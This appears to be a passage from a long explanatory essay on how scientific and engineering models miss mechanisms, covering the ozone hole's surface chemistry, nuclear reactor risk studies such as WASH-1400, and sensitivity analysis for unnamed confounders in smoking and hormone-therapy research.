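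Solomon, Garcia and colleagues, including Rowland, proposed the second step's surface reaction in *On the depletion of Antarctic ozone* (1986). When they added it to a model, the calculated ozone losses resembled those observed at Halley, and the results fitted what was known about nitrogen compounds over Antarctica. Another surface reaction, between chlorine nitrate and water, gave similar losses, so the fit alone couldn't show which reaction was responsible. Chemists worked out the fifth step a year later.

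Ozone was falling by 0.6% a day in September. A rough calculation from the time showed that the available chlorine could destroy ozone that fast only if practically all of it was active, with almost none stored in reservoirs. Better values for the reactions already in the old models would not have made that much chlorine active, because the models lacked a process that emptied both reservoirs.

The two rival explanations did not involve chlorine from CFCs. One was that air with little ozone was rising from below, and the other was that particles from an active sun had produced nitrogen oxides, which also destroy ozone.

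NASA sent an expedition to Antarctica in 1986 and two more in 1987, one of which flew instruments into the isolated air. The amount of ClO rose steeply as the aircraft entered the region with little ozone. NASA released the first findings on 30 September 1987, and they strongly supported the chemical explanation. In a review, Solomon (1999) counts the large amounts of ClO among the signs that identify CFCs as the main cause.

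### A reaction that several people had dismissed

Chemists had known from the start that they were leaving out reactions on surfaces. Molina and Rowland wrote in 1974 that their calculations covered only reactions between gases, and that "essentially nothing is known" about reactions of chlorine on particles in the stratosphere. The NASA scientists who described the chlorine cycle also asked for research on particles.

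Reviewers mostly considered whether particles might protect the ozone by absorbing chlorine and carrying it down until rain washed it out. An appendix to the Academy's 1976 review correctly concluded that this removal was negligible, but it didn't settle whether particles could increase ozone loss by releasing chlorine from the compounds that stored it. A model without surface reactions looks cautious if the only ones people have in mind would reduce the damage.

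In 1975 the chemists Richard Cadle, Paul Crutzen and Dieter Ehhalt used a computer model to study a reaction involving a nitrogen compound on the surface of sulphate droplets. The results suggested it could matter only below an altitude of about 25 km. They concluded that surface reactions were possible but that nobody had shown them to be important. Crutzen later said the reaction rate they had used was far too slow, and that the result had discredited the whole idea.

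After the Mexican volcano El Chichón erupted in 1982 and filled the stratosphere with particles, Rowland's group tested in the laboratory whether chlorine nitrate would react on surfaces. It reacted almost instantly, even when they coated the container with paraffin and other materials that chemists use to prevent such reactions. Rowland still thought the result was irrelevant because he believed the stratosphere had almost no surfaces.

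Molina, by then working separately, measured the reaction between hydrogen chloride and chlorine nitrate and sometimes found it very fast. His group attributed the speed to the Teflon in their apparatus. They acknowledged that the reaction might happen on particles in the stratosphere, but thought it unlikely to contribute much. Their paper appeared one month after the discovery of the ozone hole.

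The surfaces existed in polar clouds, which members of Robert Scott's expedition had recorded in 1910–1912. Farman knew about the clouds from working in Antarctica in the 1950s, but he was a geophysicist, and most of the chemists had never heard of them. Oppenheimer and colleagues attribute much of the failure to this separation between fields. Chemists also thought that hydrogen chloride hardly dissolved in ice, based on nineteenth-century tests just below freezing. Molina's group repeated the tests near −78°C after the discovery of the ozone hole and found that considerably more dissolved.

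The mechanism was partly known. Chemists had considered surface reactions as a class and set them aside, and two laboratories had seen chlorine nitrate react quickly on surfaces, but nobody had connected that result with the polar clouds. A causal diagram of the models would have included hydrogen chloride and chlorine nitrate but lacked the arrow between them. The clouds were more like the ammonia, because nothing in a model of reactions between gases would lead a chemist to think of them.

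This difference matters for an audit because people who dismiss a mechanism usually leave a reason, and an inspector can find errors in it. Here, the chemists argued that particles don't matter because ozone loss happens at about 40 km, where particles are scarce. But the 40 km figure came from models without surface reactions. The chemists were using the models' output to decide what the models could leave out, and a careful reader could have noticed this without knowing anything about Antarctica.

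An inspector could also have asked under what conditions the reaction would stop being negligible. The laboratory results suggested this would happen anywhere in the stratosphere with enough surfaces, and a polar meteorologist could have named such a place. An AI auditor that had read both the chemistry and the expedition records might have made the connection. However, nobody had measured how much hydrogen chloride dissolves in very cold ice, so the auditor could have recommended an experiment but not predicted the hole.

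This was harder than it looks in hindsight. Atmospheric chemists ignored many processes, mostly for good reason. Tony Cox, a Cambridge chemist, recalled that the atmosphere was complicated enough without worrying about minor effects. An auditor who challenged every dismissed reaction would have used a lot of laboratory time on ones that were negligible. It would have made sense to start with reactions that had behaved strangely in experiments, and those of chlorine nitrate would have been near the top of the list.

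### What the models got right

The gas-phase chemistry was incomplete but not wrong. Solomon reports that those reactions had destroyed about 10% of the ozone near 40 km, as predicted. The models also identified the right chemicals. The United States banned CFCs as aerosol propellants in 1978, before anyone had observed any ozone loss and seven years before the announcement from Halley.

CFCs take years to reach the height at which they break up, and they stay in the atmosphere for decades. Molina and Rowland warned in 1974 that once anyone could observe an effect, it would probably keep getting worse for some time, even if emissions fell. A decision review that began only after the first measured damage would therefore have come too late to prevent much of what followed.

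The changing estimates were a poor guide to the problem's urgency. Between 1979 and 1984, the projected ozone loss fell from 16.5% to between 2% and 4%, while ozone over Halley was declining rapidly. Each revision used better measurements, yet a government that followed the reviews would have become less worried as the danger grew. In *Learning about ozone depletion*, Crutzen and Oppenheimer (2008) use this history to argue that scientific progress can mislead policy makers, particularly when scientists have few observations and a simplified model of a complex system.

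In a Citation Classic commentary (1987), Rowland credited concern about CFCs with producing an international convention in 1985 and an agreement to control emissions in September 1987. Governments concluded that agreement, the Montreal Protocol, two weeks before NASA released the aircraft findings. When they acted, they had a model that predicted ozone loss from CFCs but couldn't explain the hole, and no one had confirmed that CFCs were causing it.

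## Nuclear reactor risk studies and the accidents they left out

The ozone reviewers gave a range for the loss they expected but never estimated the chance that they had missed something, so it is hard to say how overconfident they were. Reactor safety allows a better test. In 1975 a US government study estimated how often a power reactor's core would melt, and gave an error band. The world's reactors have now run for about 21,000 reactor-years (one reactor running for one year), and several cores have melted.

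### From a power cut to a damaged core

A probabilistic risk assessment is a model of a plant that analysts use to work out what can go wrong, how likely it is and what would follow. They start with a disturbance, such as a power cut, and draw an event tree that branches forward in time according to whether each safety system works. Fault trees then supply the probability that each system fails. In an invented plant, one path through the event tree might go like this:

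1. The plant loses its outside electricity supply 0.05 times a year, or once every 20 years on average.
2. Both emergency generators fail. Each fails to start 2% of the time, which gives 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004 if they fail independently. A shared fault, such as dirty fuel, adds another 0.0006, so the fault tree's total is 0.001.
3. In 10% of these cases, nobody restores the power before the core overheats.

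Multiplying the three gives 0.05 × 0.001 × 0.1 = 0.000005 per year, or one damaged core in 200,000 years. Analysts call each path that ends in core damage an accident sequence. They calculate the frequency of every sequence in the same way and add up the results to get the core-damage frequency.

Now suppose that once in 10,000 years a flood cuts the outside supply, disables both generators and keeps repair crews away. That adds 0.0001 per year to the real risk, 20 times as much as the power cut. If nobody included the flood in the tree, the sum has no term for it, so it contributes zero to the calculated risk. Unlike the tree for the car that wouldn't start, this one also has no branch for "all other problems".

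The error band doesn't cover the flood, because analysts usually calculate the band by varying the numbers in the model, and a sequence left out of the model has no numbers to vary. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking* (Siu, Stutzke and colleagues, 2016), a guide for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), confirms that published ranges typically reflect only uncertainty about the model's parameters.

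### WASH-1400 and its reviewers

In 1957 the US government had little evidence beyond a poll of experts, who put the chance of a catastrophic reactor accident at around one in a million per reactor-year, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975, known as WASH-1400, was the first comprehensive risk assessment of nuclear power plants. A team led by the engineer Norman Rasmussen analysed two American reactors in detail and extended the results to 98 others. They estimated that a core would melt about once in 20,000 reactor-years and thought the true rate was within a factor of 5 of this, between once in 4,000 and once in 100,000 reactor-years.

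After a long controversy, the NRC asked seven experts to review the study, some of them past critics and some past defenders. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) judged the method sound and a clear advance on earlier ones. But after a year's work they couldn't say whether the core-melt estimate was too high or too low. Rasmussen's team had often chosen cautious values and had given operators no credit for improvising in an emergency, which would raise the estimate. But the team had also dealt poorly with failures that share a cause and might have missed whole accident sequences, which would lower it. The reviewers were certain only that the error band, a factor of 5, was too narrow, and they declined to suggest a replacement.

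Lewis and colleagues' clearest example concerned control rods, which shut a reactor down. Rasmussen's team needed the probability that three neighbouring rods in a boiling-water reactor would all fail. A single rod failed about once in 10,000 attempts. If rods fail independently, the chance of losing all three is one in a trillion. If one failure in a hundred affects all the rods, the chance is one in a million. The team multiplied these two figures and took the square root, which gave one in a billion. Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness of this procedure "boggles the mind". An ordinary average would have given about one in two million, a risk 500 times as high.

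This flaw was in something the team had written down, and inspection found it. Even so, the reviewers complained that WASH-1400 was "inscrutable" and that it was very hard to follow any calculation from beginning to end. They thought this had made proper peer review very difficult.

The group was divided on completeness. Its members accepted that no analysis can list every possible accident, so they asked whether WASH-1400 had missed any sequence that would at least double the total risk. None had come to light in the three years since publication, and reactors had run for several hundred reactor-years without a melted core. Some members concluded from this record that missing sequences could multiply the risk by a small factor at most. Others had "a nagging uncertainty that something will turn up". One member, the physicist Frank von Hippel, doubted that anyone could use the method to show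 with high confidence that core melts were much rarer than operating experience alone had established.

### The fire at Browns Ferry

The reviewers were also unconvinced that fires and earthquakes added as little to the risk as WASH-1400 implied. In March 1975, between the draft and the final version, a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama disabled a set of safety systems that were supposed to be independent. At the worst point, five and a half hours in, operators had lost control of all eleven pressure relief valves. The only water still reaching the reactor came from a pump intended for something else. That pump was too small to keep up for long, but the operators repaired the valves in time.

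Rasmussen's team added an analysis of the fire to the final version. Seven of the valves had failed early and the last four after five and a half hours. The team estimated a 63% chance that those four would have failed sooner, assuming that the valves failed at random with an average life of five and a half hours. In fact the valves had run out of compressed air because the operators had used them so often, so even with a real accident to study, the team left out the mechanism and used a probability instead. Lewis and colleagues pointed out that the same formula would give a car that ran out of fuel after 250 miles on one full tank about one chance in seven of going 500 miles on the next.

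In Moore and Healy's terms, the reviewers accused Rasmussen's team of overprecision and left open whether it had also been too optimistic. Lewis said in an interview for The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors* that he thought Rasmussen agreed about the uncertainty. Even a defence of the study, Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, argues that WASH-1400's error bars were too small by a factor of 13, though it also argues that the study's average risk was probably 12 times too high.

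### Counting near misses

The reviewers also recommended looking more closely at what was already going wrong in operating plants. Minarick and Kukielka (1982) did this for 1969 to 1979 in *Precursors to Potential Severe Core Damage Accidents*, using the reports that American plants must file when something fails. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies*, Minarick and Kukielka screened 19,400 reports, examined 529 in detail and found 169 precursors, events that could have been the first part of a serious accident. They considered 52 significant.

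For each precursor, they estimated the chance that it would have led to core damage, given what had already failed. If only one safety system was left, and it fails once in 1,000 attempts, the event counts as 0.001 of an accident. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, which did damage the core, counts as 1. Adding up these probabilities and dividing by the number of reactor-years gives the frequency of core damage.

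The result was between 1.7 and 4.5 severe accidents per 1,000 reactor-years, 34 to 90 times WASH-1400's estimate. According to a Nuclear Regulatory Commission summary, the main contributors were Three Mile Island, a loss of instruments at the Rancho Seco plant in California, and the Browns Ferry fire.

The estimate was controversial, and the industry's Institute of Nuclear Power Operations published its own review within months. According to minutes kept by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the researchers then set out to use more data from individual plants, which suggests that critics had objected to treating the plants as alike. An estimate that depends on three events is also imprecise, and owners had changed their plants in response to all three. But American reactors had run for only a few hundred reactor-years by 1979, so Three Mile Island alone puts the rate at around 2 per 1,000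 reactor-years. Refining the analysis of the other two events could not have lowered the estimate to WASH-1400's level.

A precursor study still needs an event tree to work out what would have happened next, so it can miss things too. But it counts events that actually happened, whether or not anyone had thought of them. The Browns Ferry fire weighed heavily in the precursor study, while a reader of WASH-1400 would not have identified fire as an important way for an accident to begin.

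### Predictions against accidents

The simplest test is to count the accidents, but there is no official list. *Calculating nuclear accident probabilities from empirical frequencies* (2014) is one of several attempts to reconstruct the record from published literature, and its results depend on what counts as an accident. Siu and colleagues compare counts ranging from three to eleven accidents. A count near the middle of that range includes six damaged cores in 15,400 reactor-years up to 2012: Fermi 1 near Detroit, Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, and three reactors at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan. No power reactor has melted down since then, and about 420 have been running, so the total is now roughly 21,000 reactor-years, or one damaged core every 3,500 reactor-years. Rose and Sweeting (2016) reached a similar figure of one in 3,704 reactor-years.

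| Basis of the estimate | Damaged cores per 10,000 reactor-years | Range |
|---|---|---|
| WASH-1400 (core melts only) | 0.5 | 0.1 to 2.5 |
| US precursors, 1969–1979 | – | 17 to 45 |
| US accidents: one in 3,840 reactor-years | 3 | 0.1 to 8 |
| World accidents up to 2012: six in 15,400 | 4 | 2 to 7 |
| World accidents up to 2026: six in about 21,000 | 3 | 1 to 5 |
| Recent risk assessments of 61 US reactors | 0.5 | 0.04 to 1, depending on the plant |

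The ranges for the accident counts run from the 5th to the 95th percentile and allow only for chance.

WASH-1400's central estimate implies about one melted core in 21,000 reactor-years. There have been six, or four if Fukushima counts once, so the estimate looks about four to six times too low. That is close to the edge of the error band that Lewis and colleagues thought too narrow. The American record of 3,840 reactor-years is too short to show whether the estimate is wrong, because the estimate implies 0.2 accidents over that period and about a 17% chance of at least one. The claim that WASH-1400 was 12 times too pessimistic fits the record less well, because it would have given Three Mile Island only a few percent chance of happening.

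Siu and colleagues object to this kind of count because it treats all reactors as interchangeable. Chernobyl was a Soviet design, Fermi 1 used liquid sodium as a coolant, and WASH-1400 covered neither type. Excluding them leaves two accidents, compared with about one expected from WASH-1400's estimates, and chance could easily explain the difference. Even among American boiling-water reactors, estimated core-damage frequencies differ more than tenfold. Plants also change, partly in response to accidents, so a count that includes the 1960s may be of little use for judging a reactor running today.

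Researchers disagree about how much reactor safety has improved. Rose and Sweeting found little or no sign that the industry had learned from accidents, depending on which database they used. But with so few meltdowns, anything short of a large improvement would be hard to detect. A broader analysis of events that cost more than $20 million found that they became much rarer after Chernobyl in 1986 and that their rate then stayed about the same, according to Scientists for Global Responsibility's *Statistically assessing of the risks of commercial nuclear energy*.

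Rose and Sweeting also warned in March 2016 that more than one core melt could occur within the next decade, but none did. The chance of a decade without a melt was about 30% at their estimated rate and 80% at WASH-1400's, so the outcome slightly favours WASH-1400's lower rate.

Raju (2016), in *Estimating the Frequency of Nuclear Accidents*, concludes that the accident record rules out the industry's risk figures at a very high confidence level, even with generous allowances for regional differences and rising safety standards. This is a convincing argument against applying very low figures to the reactors that have been running. Estimates for new designs are as low as 4 in 100 million per reactor-year. At that rate, about 0.0008 accidents would be expected over the whole history of nuclear power. But reactors with estimates that low have hardly operated, so their own record can't yet confirm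 or refute the estimates. In its 1990 study of five American plants, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission advised caution about any core-damage frequency below 1 in 100,000, because of remaining uncertainties in the method.

If the totals are much too low, the models probably omit accident sequences or wrongly treat some failures as independent. Errors in the individual numbers are a less likely cause. Siu and colleagues report that the failure rates of pumps, valves and other components in later risk assessments generally agree with operating experience. The estimates for whole safety systems also agree with it for four of the five types that researchers compared. Early guesses about how often disturbances occur were too high.

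### What the models had of Three Mile Island and Fukushima

At Three Mile Island in March 1979, the pumps that supply water to the steam generators stopped. A relief valve opened to release pressure and then stuck open, so the reactor slowly lost cooling water. The operators concluded from misleading instrument readings that the reactor had too much water, and they cut back the emergency cooling. About half the core melted.

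WASH-1400 had pointed to the kind of accident that happened at Three Mile Island. It found that routine disturbances, small leaks and human error were important contributors to the risk. However, it hadn't analysed a reactor of this design, and it mostly considered operators who fail to take a necessary step, not operators who turn down a working system. Six months before the accident, Lewis and colleagues had complained that neither the NRC's research nor its regulation gave these findings enough weight.

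At Fukushima Daiichi in March 2011, an earthquake cut the outside power supply, and a tsunami then flooded generators, electrical equipment and the pumps that supplied seawater for cooling. Risk assessments had shown for decades that a total loss of power, or of the water that carries heat away, could be a leading cause of core damage. They had also identified earthquakes and floods as possible triggers, but they generally did not include a tsunami that would cause both losses at once at several neighbouring reactors. Analysts usually modelled one reactor at a time, and Siu and colleagues acknowledge that methods for tsunamis are less mature than those for failures inside the plant. Japan began to require regular risk assessments only after the accident, and these now cover tsunamis.

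Siu and colleagues reply to critics that a risk assessment isn't meant to predict the next accident, just as a gambler who knows the odds can't predict the next roll of the dice. That is a fair defence if the model included the accident sequence and gave it a low probability, but not if the model omitted the sequence and so gave it no probability at all.

For both accidents, the models already included the main parts of the plant, and the omissions were mostly connections between those parts. The tsunami connected systems that a fault tree might treat as independent, and a misleading instrument connected a leak to the operators' decision to cut the cooling. These omissions are more like the warm pipes at the water plant than the ammonia. An inspector could look for other missing connections by asking, for each pair of safety systems, what might disable both.

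### Accidents that modelling brought to light

The strongest evidence in favour of WASH-1400 is that building it showed that earlier safety analysis had misjudged which failures mattered. Analysts had concentrated on the largest accident that a plant had to withstand, a break in one of the main cooling pipes, because they assumed that a plant that could survive this could survive anything smaller. When Rasmussen's team traced the accident sequences one by one, they found that a small break could contribute more to the risk, partly because small breaks are more common. They also found that equipment the industry had classed as unimportant for safety, such as a backup supply of water to the steam generators, mattered a great deal.

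In the pressurised-water reactor the analysts studied, the biggest single contributor to the risk of a core melt was a problem with check valves, which let water flow only one way. The analysts found this weakness before it caused a meltdown, and because the model included it as a specific sequence of events, engineers knew what to fix. By the time of the 1978 review, the problem had already been dealt with at the reactors concerned.

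Around 1990, a French team found that under some conditions a reactor could be about as likely to suffer core damage while shut down as at full power, though analysts had concentrated on full power. The NRC's study of the same year lists problems that analysis and operating experience had uncovered since WASH-1400, including failing pump seals and links between systems thought to be separate. It also notes new ways for operators to recover from an accident, which make plants safer than earlier models implied because those models had left them out.

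Analysts developed detailed fire models only after the Browns Ferry fire, and then found that fires were a significant part of the risk at many plants. So a formal model did help people find omissions, but they recognized some of the important ones only after an accident.

Most of these omissions are not visible in the total risk estimates. WASH-1400 implied about one core melt every 200 years for a fleet of 100 reactors, and Siu and colleagues get almost the same figure for core damage in the American fleet in 2016. They call the match largely a coincidence. The newer figure includes fires, floods and earthquakes, which WASH-1400 left out of its total, but it also reflects improvements that owners have since made to their plants. Someone who compared only the two totals might conclude that the original model was complete.

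### How regulators handle what is missing

The NRC now calls this problem completeness uncertainty, which is uncertainty that comes from what an assessment leaves out. *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues, 2017), the current revision of NUREG-1855, separates it from uncertainty about a model's parameters and about the choice of model. It includes both known omissions, such as a hazard that the analysts decided not to model, and omissions that nobody has recognised. Siu and colleagues write that analysts typically don't quantify completeness uncertainty.

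Analysts can bound the risk from a known omission and screen it out if the bound is small enough. Suppose a risk assessment leaves out aircraft crashes. The analyst works out that aircraft hit the site at most once in 10 million years and assumes that every crash would damage the core, so crashes cause core damage at most once in 10 million years. If the plant's estimated core-damage frequency is 1 in 20,000 per year, crashes can add at most 0.2%, and the analyst can safely leave them out.

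This takes much less work than modelling the crashes, and it gives an inspector a specific claim to dispute. However, a hundred hazards that each pass the test by the same margin could together add 20%, so someone has to keep track of the sum. Screening also misses any hazard that the analysts haven't thought of, and the bound depends on their assumptions. An analyst who considered a tsunami but assumed too low a wave could have screened out the Fukushima accident.

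The NRC also reduces its dependence on the total core-damage frequency by asking how much a proposed change to a plant would add to it. It counts an increase of less than 1 in a million per year as small. If a missing hazard is equally likely before and after the change, it cancels out when the analyst subtracts one figure from the other. It doesn't cancel out if the change removes something that was protecting the plant against that hazard, like the water plant's extra chlorine after heavy rain. Partly for this reason, the NRC relies on conventional engineering analysis, expert panels and inspections as well as risk figures.

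The 2009 version of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's guidance recommends monitoring, feedback and corrective action for hazards that nobody has recognised. In effect, the regulator supplements its audit of the model with a review of how plants operate. Meltdowns are too rare to provide much feedback, so the NRC still analyses precursors and publishes the results every year. This can reveal a missing mechanism early, but only if the mechanism causes a near miss, as fire did at Browns Ferry, before it destroys a core.

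## Smoking and hormone therapy: putting a bound on a variable nobody has named

The screening calculation for aircraft crashes works because the analysts know what they left out. Statisticians can sometimes put a bound on the effect of a variable that nobody has identified. This is probably the best answer to concerns about omissions, because inspectors don't need to find a missing variable if they can show that no plausible one would change the conclusion. Epidemiologists used this argument to defend the finding that smoking causes lung cancer. It would have been less helpful with hormone therapy, which seemed to protect women's hearts until a large trial found the opposite.

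### How a missing cause biases an estimate

Suppose an outcome Y depends on a treatment D and on a variable Z that nobody has recorded. Leaving out constants,

Y = τD + γZ + scatter

where τ is the effect of one more unit of D and γ is the effect of one more unit of Z. Suppose also that Z is higher by δ, on average, for each extra unit of D:

Z = δD + scatter

An analyst without data on Z can only compare Y with D. Putting the expression for Z into the equation for Y gives

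Y = (τ + γδ)D + scatter

The analyst's estimate of the effect of D is therefore wrong by γδ, the omitted variable's effect on the outcome times its association with the treatment. Cinelli and Hazlett (2020), in *Making sense of sensitivity*, call this the variable's "impact times its imbalance". If either factor is zero, leaving out Z doesn't bias the estimate.

Suppose nobody at the water plant had measured organic matter, and the engineers estimated the effect of the chlorine dose from 1,000 days of records kept when human operators still set the dose. Each extra unit of dose actually adds one unit of chlorine at the tap, so τ = 1. Each unit of organic matter uses up 0.5 units of chlorine, so γ = −0.5. The operators raised the dose when the water looked murky, so organic matter was 1.2 units higher for each extra unit of dose. The bias is −0.5 × 1.2 = −0.6, and the engineers' estimate is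 0.4 instead of 1.

If the standard deviation is 0.6 for organic matter and 0.39 for the dose, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.37 to 0.43. With 10,000 days of records, it would run from 0.39 to 0.41. The interval accounts only for chance, so more data would make the engineers more confident in an estimate that is wrong.

The wrong number still predicts well as long as the operators keep choosing doses the same way, because high doses coincide with murky water. It fails when someone uses it to choose a dose. Suppose an AI controller cuts the dose by 0.5 to save chlorine on a day when the expected level at the tap is 0.6. The model predicts that the level will fall by 0.2, to 0.4, but it falls by 0.5, to 0.1, which is below the danger line. A runtime monitor that had compared the model's predictions with the results of the operators' doses would have found nothing wrong.

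Researchers often use the formula without any numbers, and, as *Omitted variable bias sensitivity analysis with clustered treatment assignment* (2026) describes, they "sign the bias" by reasoning about the direction of each association. For example, organic matter lowers chlorine and goes with higher doses, so the true effect of the dose must be larger than the estimate. But this works only for a variable that somebody has thought of. For an unnamed variable, the inspector needs a limit on how strong it could be.

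### Fisher's hidden gene

By the late 1950s, studies had found that smokers died of lung cancer about nine times as often as nonsmokers. The statistician Ronald Fisher argued that a common cause of smoking and lung cancer, rather than smoking itself, might explain the difference. According to Poole's *On the Origin of Risk Relativism*, Fisher couldn't name this cause but believed it was genetic.

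In 1959, Cornfield, Haenszel and colleagues, in *Smoking and lung cancer*, worked out how common such a factor would have to be. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. Suppose smoking has no effect. A share p₁ of smokers and a smaller share p₀ of nonsmokers have a hidden factor that raises the risk of lung cancer.
2. The factor makes the biggest difference between the two groups if nobody gets lung cancer without it. Each group's risk is then proportional to the share of people who have the factor, so the relative risk is p₁/p₀.
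3. Any other causes add the same risk to both groups, which brings the relative risk closer to 1.
4. So p₁/p₀ must be at least as large as the relative risk that researchers observe.

Fisher's factor would therefore have to be at least nine times as common among smokers as among nonsmokers. At most one in nine nonsmokers could have it, because otherwise more than 100% of smokers would need to have it. Zwahlen (2009), in *Cornfield on cigarette smoking and lung cancer and how to assess causality*, gives a relative risk of about 60 for heavy smokers, which would limit the factor to about one nonsmoker in 60.

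Cornfield's team argued that nobody had suggested a suitable factor and nobody was likely to find one. Failing to think of a cause was poor evidence against one in the fault-tree experiments, but it is better evidence here, because a trait nine times as common among smokers would be hard to overlook. Cornfield concluded that researchers would probably have noticed such a trait's link with smoking long before they noticed smoking's link with cancer, according to an article by the statistician Samuel Greenhouse quoted on Schield's web page about Cornfield. The epidemiologist Jan Vandenbroucke, whom Schield also quotes, cautions that a large relative risk makes such a factor hard to think of but doesn't rule it out.

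Researchers could also test specific candidate confounders. Abraham Lilienfeld, one of Cornfield's co-authors, compared the personalities of smokers and nonsmokers. The trait most strongly linked to smoking was very often feeling like smashing things for no good reason. It was 2.6 times as common among smokers, which is too small a difference to explain a relative risk of nine for lung cancer, even if the trait were the disease's only cause.

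Bad temper seemed a better explanation for coronary heart disease, where smokers' relative risk was only 1.7. Poole shows that subtracting the risks instead of dividing them narrowly rules it out as the full explanation. Over the 44 months of one study, smokers were about 1.3 percentage points more likely than nonsmokers to die of coronary disease. But only 2.0% of smokers had the trait, compared with 0.8% of nonsmokers, so even if bad temper had killed everyone who had it, it would have accounted for only 1.2 points of the difference. Poole suspects that researchers took longer to agree that smoking causes heart disease because they missed this. The US Surgeon General didn't unequivocally call smoking a cause of heart disease until 1979.

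### The E-value

Cornfield's argument assumed one hidden factor that each person either has or lacks. Ding and VanderWeele (2015), in *Sensitivity Analysis Without Assumptions*, derived a stronger bound that covers hidden factors of any kind and in any number. Let a be the largest ratio by which any level of the hidden factor is more common among people with the treatment than among those without it. Let b be the largest ratio by which the factor can raise the risk of the outcome. The factor can then inflate the relative risk by at most

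B = ab / (a + b − 1)

In an American study of 187,783 men, the relative risk of lung cancer for smokers was 10.73. A factor with both a and b equal to 10.73 would barely meet Cornfield's condition. Under the newer formula, it could multiply the relative risk by at most 5.63, so smokers would still have at least 1.91 times the risk of nonsmokers.

VanderWeele and Ding (2017), in *Sensitivity Analysis in Observational Research*, reduced this to a single number, the E-value. It is how large a and b would both have to be, if they were equal, to explain away the whole association. Setting a and b to E, and B to the relative risk RR, gives E² = RR × (2E − 1). The solution is

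E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

For a relative risk of 10, this is 10 + √90, or about 19.5. A factor with a smaller a would need a larger b, and vice versa. When a treatment seems protective, with a relative risk below 1, the analyst puts 1/RR into the formula.

| Finding | Relative risk (95% interval) | E-value | E-value for the end of the interval nearest 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking and lung cancer | 10.73 (8.02–14.36) | 20.9 | 15.5 |
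| Formula feeding and infant death from respiratory infection | 3.9 (1.8–8.7) | 7.3 | 3.0 |
| Breastfeeding and childhood leukaemia | 0.80 (0.71–0.91) | 1.8 | 1.4 |

The leukaemia finding is statistically significant, with a p-value below 0.001. But a hidden factor that is 1.8 times as common in one group and multiplies the risk by 1.8 could fully explain it. VanderWeele and Ding therefore consider it much weaker evidence of a causal effect than the finding on respiratory infection.

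An E-value is a threshold, not a probability, as *A Bayesian Reinterpretation of Cornfield-Type Sensitivity Analysis* (2026) points out. The paper proposes calculating the probability that hidden factors exceed the threshold. That is closer to what the water plant's inspector needs, since an allowance such as 1% is a probability. But the calculation still depends on someone's opinion of how strong hidden factors tend to be.

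### Comparing the unknown with the known

One way to form that opinion is to compare the hidden variable with variables that researchers have measured. Cinelli and Hazlett developed a method for linear models. Their robustness value is the share of the remaining variation, in both the treatment and the outcome, that a hidden variable would have to explain to reduce the estimated effect to zero. It needs only two numbers from a standard table of results. These are t, which is the estimate divided by its standard error, and the degrees of freedom, roughly the number of cases minus the number of quantities that the analyst estimated. With f² = t² / degrees of freedom,

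robustness value = ½ × (√(f⁴ + 4f²) − f²)

Their example is a survey of people from Darfur, in western Sudan, where government aircraft and a militia attacked villages in 2003 and 2004. People who had been injured scored 0.097 higher on a 0-to-1 index of support for peace. With t = 4.18 and 783 degrees of freedom, f² is 0.022 and the robustness value is 13.9%.

To judge whether a hidden variable could be that strong, Cinelli and Hazlett compared it with gender. The attackers knew little about individual villagers, but the militia targeted women for sexual violence, so gender was arguably the most important influence on who was harmed within a village. A hidden variable as strong as gender would reduce the estimate to 77% of its size, and one three times as strong would reduce it to 32%. To explain away the whole estimate, a critic would therefore have to argue for a variable more than three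 times as strong as gender, which is a much more specific claim than that something may be missing.

If the measured variable is weak, the comparison makes almost any result look safe. An informal comparison can mislead even when the measured variable is a good choice. Cinelli and Hazlett simulated a treatment with no effect and a hidden variable exactly as strong as a measured one. The estimated effect was 0.5. Adjusting for a hidden variable of that strength lowered the estimate only to 0.31 with the informal method, but correctly lowered it to zero with their own.

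The water plant shows that a high robustness value can also mislead. The engineers' estimate of 0.4 has a standard error of 0.0175, so t is about 23 and the robustness value is 51%, far higher than in Darfur. But organic matter explains 60% of the variation in the dose and 78% of the remaining variation in the chlorine at the tap. Omitting it makes the estimate less than half the real effect. An equally strong variable acting in the other direction could have produced the whole estimate by itself.

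Organic matter is such a strong confounder because the operators were responding to it. Skilled people often choose a treatment because of something they see but don't record, and that factor may matter more than anything in the data. This is a particular concern for a world model trained on records of human experts at work. Cinelli and Hazlett don't recommend a general threshold for a safe robustness value, because what counts as safe depends on how well the researcher understands why some people got the treatment.

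Sometimes the method clearly shows that a result is fragile. In an analysis of how demand responds to price, *Long Story Short* (2021) reports robustness values of about 1% to 2%, so low that small errors in measuring people's income could overturn the results. But *Challenges in Statistics* (2025), a survey of open problems in causal inference, acknowledges that in most cases somebody has to judge directly how large a bias is plausible.

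### Hormone therapy and heart disease

Hormone therapy relieves hot flashes and other symptoms of menopause, and many doctors came to believe that it also prevented heart disease. According to *Randomized Trials Built on Sand*, American prescriptions rose from 13.6 million in 1982 to 31.7 million in 1992. A 1998 analysis that pooled many observational studies found that women taking estrogen and progestin together had 0.66 times the usual risk of coronary heart disease, with a 95% interval of 0.53 to 0.84. In the Nurses' Health Study, which followed a large group of American nurses, the relative risk for women currently taking hormones was 0.61.

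The Women's Health Initiative then randomly assigned more than 16,000 women to the combined hormones or a placebo. Random assignment makes δ zero on average for every variable that exists before treatment, whether or not anyone has thought of it, so the omitted-variable bias disappears. In 2002, after about five years, the researchers reported that women taking hormones had 1.29 times the placebo group's risk of coronary heart disease (1.02 to 1.63) and 1.41 times its risk of stroke (1.07 to 1.85). The trial's interval for heart disease doesn't overlap with that of the pooled studies.

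The E-value had not been defined in 1998, but we can calculate it for the Nurses' Health Study: 1/0.61 is 1.64, which gives an E-value of 2.7. To explain the full difference between the study's 0.61 and the trial's 1.29, a hidden factor would have needed risk ratios of about 3.7 with both treatment and outcome. VanderWeele and Ding call a finding with an E-value of 3.4 moderately robust, and note that factors that affect both treatment and outcome two- or threefold aren't common. An inspector might reasonably have concluded that hormones probably did some good.

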